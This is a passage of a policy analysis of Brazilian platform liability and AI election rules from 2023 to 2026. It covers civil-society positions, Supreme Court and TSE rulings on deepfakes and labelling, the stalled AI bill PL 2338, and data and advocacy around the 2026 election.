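CDR asked the AGU to defend Article 19 before the Supreme Court, which was then deciding whether the article was constitutional. CDR wanted the court to uphold it but interpret it to make social networks and search engines liable for content with paid reach. It also wanted duties of transparency and fair procedure, and a recommendation that Congress legislate on systemic risks. It criticised Justices Dias Toffoli and Luiz Fux for trusting automated moderation too much. As evidence, it noted that Google had announced a ban on political adverts for the 2024 elections but had failed to keep paid campaign adverts out.

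CDR's view of liability had therefore changed little since 2023. It still wanted platforms to be liable for ordinary posts only after a court order, and to be liable for paid posts. The 2025 proposal on Article 19 does not mention shared liability for monetised content, which CDR had also wanted in 2023. It also omits the call to take down known electoral falsehoods, but it concerned moderation in general, so the omission does not show that CDR had abandoned the idea.

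### The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2025

The Supreme Court went further than CDR had asked. On 26 June 2025 it released its final position, declaring Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy. ARTIGO 19 explains that a platform can now be liable if it ignores a private notice about most kinds of illegal content. The court-order rule still applies to crimes against honour, such as defamation, and to private messaging and email. Once a court has found a claim offensive, platforms must remove identical copies when notified, without a new order for each.

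The court presumed platforms liable for paid adverts and artificial distribution networks such as bots, even without notice. Correio Braziliense (2025) warned that this could create legal uncertainty, but noted that platforms can escape liability by proving they acted diligently and within a reasonable time. CDR had asked for liability for paid content but had opposed the wider move to removal on notice.

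Under these general rules, the candidate accused of bribery would still need a court order against an ordinary user's post, because the accusation is a crime against honour. She would not need one if someone had paid the platform to promote the post.

The ruling left electoral law and the TSE's own rules in force alongside the new general scheme, so Article 9-E still applied. The objection that it conflicted with Article 19 became much weaker. But the court did not settle whether the categories in Article 9-E were clear enough, or whether platforms could tell from the word "immediately" when they had to act.

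The Supreme Court also seems to have borrowed from the TSE when it made platforms liable for systemic failure to prevent the mass circulation of serious illegal content, including antidemocratic acts. ARTIGO 19 noticed that this part of the ruling mistakenly cites Article 296 of the Penal Code instead of Article 286. Article 9-E contains the same error. The Supreme Court's rule is narrower, however, because failing to remove a single post does not amount to systemic failure.

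ARTIGO 19, writing for itself rather than for CDR, objected that the Supreme Court had in effect regulated platforms without the institutional capacity to make public policy. It also argued that moderation comes too late to solve the underlying problem, since platforms profit from recommending content that keeps people engaged, including harmful content. It proposed letting users choose independent services to select what they see, and requiring platforms to work with competing services.

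## The 2024 campaign, the case for an AI law and the 2026 election

The official municipal campaign, which began on 16 August 2024 ahead of the vote on 6 October, was the first test of the labelling rule and the deepfake ban. Some researchers collected examples of AI content as it appeared, while others read electoral judges' decisions. CDR spent those months campaigning for a general AI law.

### AI content in the 2024 campaign

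Data Privacy Brasil, a CDR member, ran an online observatory with Aláfia Lab and the website desinformante. From 16 August to 6 October, they mapped uses of generative AI on the main platforms, looking for possible breaches of the TSE's rules. They found campaigns using AI to make jingles and help produce content, deepfakes made by members of the public, and fake nudes of female candidates in several municipalities.

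In São Paulo, fake nude photographs of two mayoral candidates, Tabata Amaral and Marina Helena, appeared on an adult website and in messaging apps. The fact-checking organisation Agência Lupa found the original pictures. A manipulated TikTok video falsely showed the television presenter William Bonner recommending candidates for city council. In late September, a misleading video made with AI circulated in WhatsApp groups. It combined two separate harassment accusations to attack José Luiz Datena, another São Paulo mayoral candidate.

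Campaigns also used the technology openly. In one week, Bruno Reis, who was re-elected mayor of Salvador, posted two videos that the researchers classed as deepfakes made to attract engagement. Amaral's campaign had a WhatsApp chatbot called Rita that answered voters' questions, and Bruno Engler's campaign in Belo Horizonte launched one called Vot22 to publicise his proposals.

Under the 2024 rule, the Bonner video fits the deepfake ban closely, since it used a living person's image to favour candidates. The chatbots had names of their own, so they could be lawful if the campaigns disclosed the use of AI. The nude photographs were stills, so a judge would have had to rely on rules other than the ban. Political violence against women had come first in CDR's August 2023 proposals, but neither those proposals nor the deepfake ban dealt with this form of it.

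The observatory is a collection of examples, and Data Privacy Brasil's presentation of it gives no totals, so it cannot show how much AI content campaigns published or what share was labeled. The researchers could see a private message only after someone had passed it on, so they probably missed much of what circulated on WhatsApp. They also stopped at the first round, before the runoffs later in October.

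### How the regional courts applied the ban

In *Construindo Consensos*, a study for the Brazilian teaching and research institute IDP, Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) examined regional electoral court decisions. They searched the TSE's website and the legal database Jusbrasil for "deepfake" and "deep fake", singular and plural. They included only decisions made after Resolution 23.732 took effect and ended the search on 19 September 2024.

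The study is organised around the questions that judges had to settle. They had to decide what makes something a deepfake and whether a message must count as political or electoral content before an electoral court can act on it. They also had to decide whether a deepfake sent to a private group must go viral, or be capable of causing harm, to break the rule. The study ends with the points on which the courts agreed and disagreed.

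Article 9-C's ban on deepfakes sets no minimum audience and does not mention damage to the election, which appears only in the article's separate prohibition on false content. A court that required wide circulation or potential harm would therefore narrow the ban. Requiring wide circulation would also make the ban hard to enforce in private groups, where outsiders cannot easily measure how far a message has spread.

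The search would also have missed a decision about a cloned voice if the judge described it only as "artificial intelligence" or "manipulation". It did not cover the last 17 days before the vote. Judges rule only on what someone brings to them, so a deepfake that stayed in a family's WhatsApp group would not have appeared in the results.

In a master's thesis at the same institute, Macedo (2025) examined decisions by the TSE and the regional courts from 2018 to 2024. Most of that period predates the ban. Macedo also uses "deepfake" more broadly than the resolution does, to include manipulated still images. The analysis is qualitative, so it can help explain how judges reasoned but cannot show how common deepfakes were.

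Abradep also drew on court decisions, including one from an electoral zone in São Paulo, when it criticized how the 2024 rule separates deepfakes from other generative AI content.

### The coalition's case for an AI law

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) published its *Open Letter* on AI regulation on 8 July 2024, while the Senate was considering PL 2338. CDR argued that developers make choices about the technology they build and can decide not to release a system if the safeguards for transparency, quality control and accountability are inadequate. It also accused the industry of trying to prevent a vote through last-minute amendments, requests for more hearings, and trips and private events for senators.

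It set out what it wanted from the bill more concretely in an October leaflet, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos* ("Artificial intelligence is already affecting everyone"). The leaflet links articles in the July version of the bill to the rights they would protect. People would be entitled to:

- know when they are interacting with an AI system;
- understand and contest its decisions, recommendations and predictions, and ask for a review;
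- have unfair or illegal discrimination corrected;
- have human oversight that prevents or reduces risks to their rights.

The bill sorts AI systems by risk, prohibiting some uses and placing heavier duties on others it classes as high-risk. CDR supported requiring a risk assessment of each system before it went on the market, with public participation in assessments of its effects on society. CDR also wanted scrutiny of systems that affect hiring and working conditions. Its main objection was that the bill still lacked a ban on facial recognition in public security and criminal justice.

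CDR's clearest demand on generative AI was that developers be required to obtain artists' consent and pay them when using their work to train AI. Sérgio Branco, a director of the former CDR member ITS-Rio, criticised the payment rule at a congressional hearing in August 2026, recorded in Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026). He argued that developers could move training to countries where it is free, leaving Brazilian artists unpaid and Brazil dependent on foreign models. He also argued that large companies could afford licences that start-ups and non-profits could not. He suggested gradual or different rules according to a developer's size.

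The leaflet mentions elections only briefly. As an example of harm to political parties, CDR cited a report that Google's system had compiled short biographies of candidates in search results, although the company had publicly said it would not allow this. CDR also mentioned fake nudes of teenage students and Instagram adverts for apps that make such images, and linked to the observatory run by Data Privacy Brasil and its partners. The leaflet does not discuss fake campaign videos, the TSE's labels or its deepfake ban, and CDR did not present the bill as a remedy for electoral disinformation.

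The rights that CDR emphasised mainly protect people who interact with an AI system or are affected by its decisions. The right to know that one is talking to a machine would help a voter who uses a campaign chatbot, but it would do little for a voter who hears a cloned voice in a forwarded message, because that voter never interacts with the system that produced it. The TSE's rule suits the second case better because it places the duty on whoever is responsible for the advertising.

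The passages of PL 2338 on the integrity of information were more closely connected to disinformation. The Senate's AI committee weakened them in December 2024. Senator Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, had argued that they could harm free expression. Brasil de Fato reported that André Fernandes, director of a Recife research institute that belongs to CDR, said the changes watered down the bill. His statement is not evidence of a decision by the coalition.

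### The bill stalls in the Chamber

The committee approved its version on 5 December 2024 after examining 197 amendments, according to the Senado Federal record. The full Senate passed the bill the following week. In April 2025 the Chamber of Deputies sent it to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede continued its campaign there, sending the committee a paper on the bill's list of rights in August 2025. On 10 December it published a letter asking Ribeiro to release his report and allow time to study any changes to the Senate's text, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025).

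The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, would hold a vote only if there was agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. In July 2026 Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 3 August, the special committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's report. As in 2024, Brazil went into an election with the TSE's rules on AI but no general AI law.

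### The revised rule of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the TSE approved its AI rules for the general election. The rules kept the basic labelling duty (TSE, 2026), and the main addition was a ban around polling day. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that the justices voted unanimously to prohibit posting altered content on social media from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban covers changes to candidates' images and voices.

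Some content that is lawful with a label at other times therefore becomes unlawful during this period. A stricter rule makes sense because a candidate has little time to answer a fake released two days before the vote. The ban also starts a day earlier than the 2024 ban on paid online campaign adverts.

The TSE text for 2026 also requires platforms that sell promotion for political or electoral posts to give advertisers a specific field for declaring that they used AI. This helps platforms know which adverts need a label, but it depends on advertisers being honest. CDR had already criticised the same weakness in how platforms identified electoral adverts. The field does not cover posts that no one pays to promote.

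ARTICLE 19, IRIS and Aláfia Lab published a joint assessment that month. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) wrote that the new resolution had both important advances and problematic points. They considered AI alongside older campaign problems, such as disinformation and algorithmic targeting of messages.

IRIS (2026) had also sent the court its own proposals, which concentrated on fair procedure in content moderation, the challenges of AI, the balance of platforms' duties and paid promotion of illegal electoral content. It complained that the online form accepted comments only on new provisions, a limit that matters because many of the difficulties with labels and deepfakes came from the 2024 text.

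CDR has no known position of its own on the 2026 rule. Members and former members contributed to the debate through the submissions by IRIS and Data Privacy Brasil and the joint assessment, but these do not establish that they shared a view.

### The court narrows its definition of a deepfake

The limits of the ban came into dispute during the presidential campaign. At the convention where it nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the Liberal Party showed an AI-generated video of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing him. A federation led by the Workers' Party complained to the TSE, arguing that the video was early campaigning and broke the ban on deepfakes.

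*Eleições 2026* (Grecchi, 2026) reported on 13 August that the court might decide the case that day. The justices were still due to discuss the limits on AI on 18 August, according to *TSE discute limites para uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições* (Brasil de Fato, 2026). The decision could affect more than 50 other cases, according to *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). Some of those cases concerned videos that simulated political endorsements and cited nonexistent polls.

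On 1 September, the court adopted a new test for deepfakes, described in Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or expression of a living, dead or fictitious person. The justices decided by five votes to two that the ban applies only to electoral advertising. They held by four to three that broadcasting a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning, and rejected the federation's urgent request by the same margin.

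The realism test addresses part of the earlier criticism of Article 9-C. A cartoon mascot reading a manifesto or an obvious caricature of a mayor should no longer count as a deepfake. The test would also protect some of the lawful criticism that CDR had long worried about, although the coalition is not known to have commented on the ruling. A lifelike invented presenter could still break the ban, as could a convincing clone of a candidate's voice, even with her consent.

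Under the test, however, judges now have to decide how realistic a video is, and reasonable people may disagree. This makes decisions somewhat slower than under a broad ban, whose speed made it attractive in a short campaign.

Limiting the ban to electoral advertising may matter more. In 2024 the TSE had extended the deepfake rules to political content published before the official campaign. After the ruling, a realistic AI-generated endorsement may escape the ban if the court does not consider it advertising, even if many people see it online. Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who had argued for preventive measures against deepfakes, dissented on this point. So did Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who had chaired the committee of jurists whose work led to PL 2338.

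### What the 2026 figures measure

Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, counted more than 9,500 cases about disinformation and digital advertising in the electoral courts before the first round, up from 3,400 in the same period of 2022. The comparison is reasonable because both were general elections, but the category covers much more than AI.

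An observatory at IDP and Jusbrasil made a narrower count and found 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reported a 356% rise in electoral court decisions on deepfakes in 2026. It is unclear which periods the percentage compares. A comparison with the same months of 2024 would be more informative than one with 2025, when Brazil had no regular election.

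A rise of 356% means the later figure is about four and a half times the earlier one. If the total of 403 decisions includes both periods and they do not overlap, the earlier period had at most 72 decisions and the later one fewer than 330. The increase could reflect more deepfakes, but it could also reflect lawyers' greater familiarity with a ban that had existed only since 2024.

Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that Lupa's VigIA project analysed 920 items made with AI during the 2026 election period and classed 554 of them (60%) as deepfakes. Most of the posts lacked the label that the electoral rules required, which is the most direct evidence that many people ignored the labelling rule. The 60% figure cannot be generalised to all AI content, because fact-checkers tend to examine material that already looks suspicious.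 Lupa's definition of a deepfake may also be wider than the court's, especially after the September ruling. The 2024 observatory gave no totals, so its findings cannot be used to measure change between the two elections.

### The October letter against the platforms

Nine days before the presidential runoff on 25 October, the non-profit CTRL+Z (2026), in *Todos os olhos no Brasil*, announced a letter signed by more than 100 organisations and academics, accusing large technology companies of systematically breaking Brazil's electoral rules. The companies had given the electoral courts compliance plans before the first round, but CTRL+Z said they had not kept their promises. It also criticised the TSE for not using all its powers of oversight.

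Several of the charges concerned AI. CTRL+Z said that generative AI systems were ranking and recommending candidates and that deepfakes were circulating without labels. It cited research by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta had accepted money from foreign accounts to promote political adverts containing deepfakes. It also cited MonitorA, the project on political violence, which found signs of AI generation in one in four offensive images of female candidates.

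CTRL+Z also said that irregular adverts had appeared on Meta, Kwai and Google during the legal silence period, and that platforms had taken down the profiles of journalists, social movements and academic centres without explanation or a chance to appeal. It cited NetLab's finding of thousands of Meta adverts that attacked institutions or cast doubt on how the election was being run. This finding is weaker evidence of lawbreaking, since criticism of an institution can be lawful.

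The letter asked the Brazilian authorities to end arbitrary moderation and ensure that platforms gave clear reasons and a right of appeal. It also called for identity checks on advertisers, transparency about their funding sources, and monitoring by the United Nations and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The demands for reasons, appeals and advertising transparency closely match what CDR had sought since 2023.

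No company is known to have replied to the letter. Meta did answer a separate complaint from President Lula's campaign, whose Instagram account it had blocked on 23 September and restored six days later without explanation. *In Brazil's Runoff, Lula Faces Bolsonaro, Trump—and Big Tech* (Arnaudo, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "The allegations are simply false and not supported by the facts." Federal prosecutors sued Meta on 21 October over blocked accounts. They sought more human moderation, a way for users to ask for a person to intervene, and daily fines of R$500,000 per account taken offline if Meta failed to comply.

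There is no evidence that CDR signed the letter. CTRL+Z's announcement lists 15 of the signatories, including ARTICLE 19 but not the coalition, and CTRL+Z was still collecting signatures at the time. Arnaudo reported that ARTICLE 19 had also joined CTRL+Z and two other organisations in calling for an investigation into alleged political bias in Meta's moderation. ARTICLE 19 signed the letter and joined that call in its own name.
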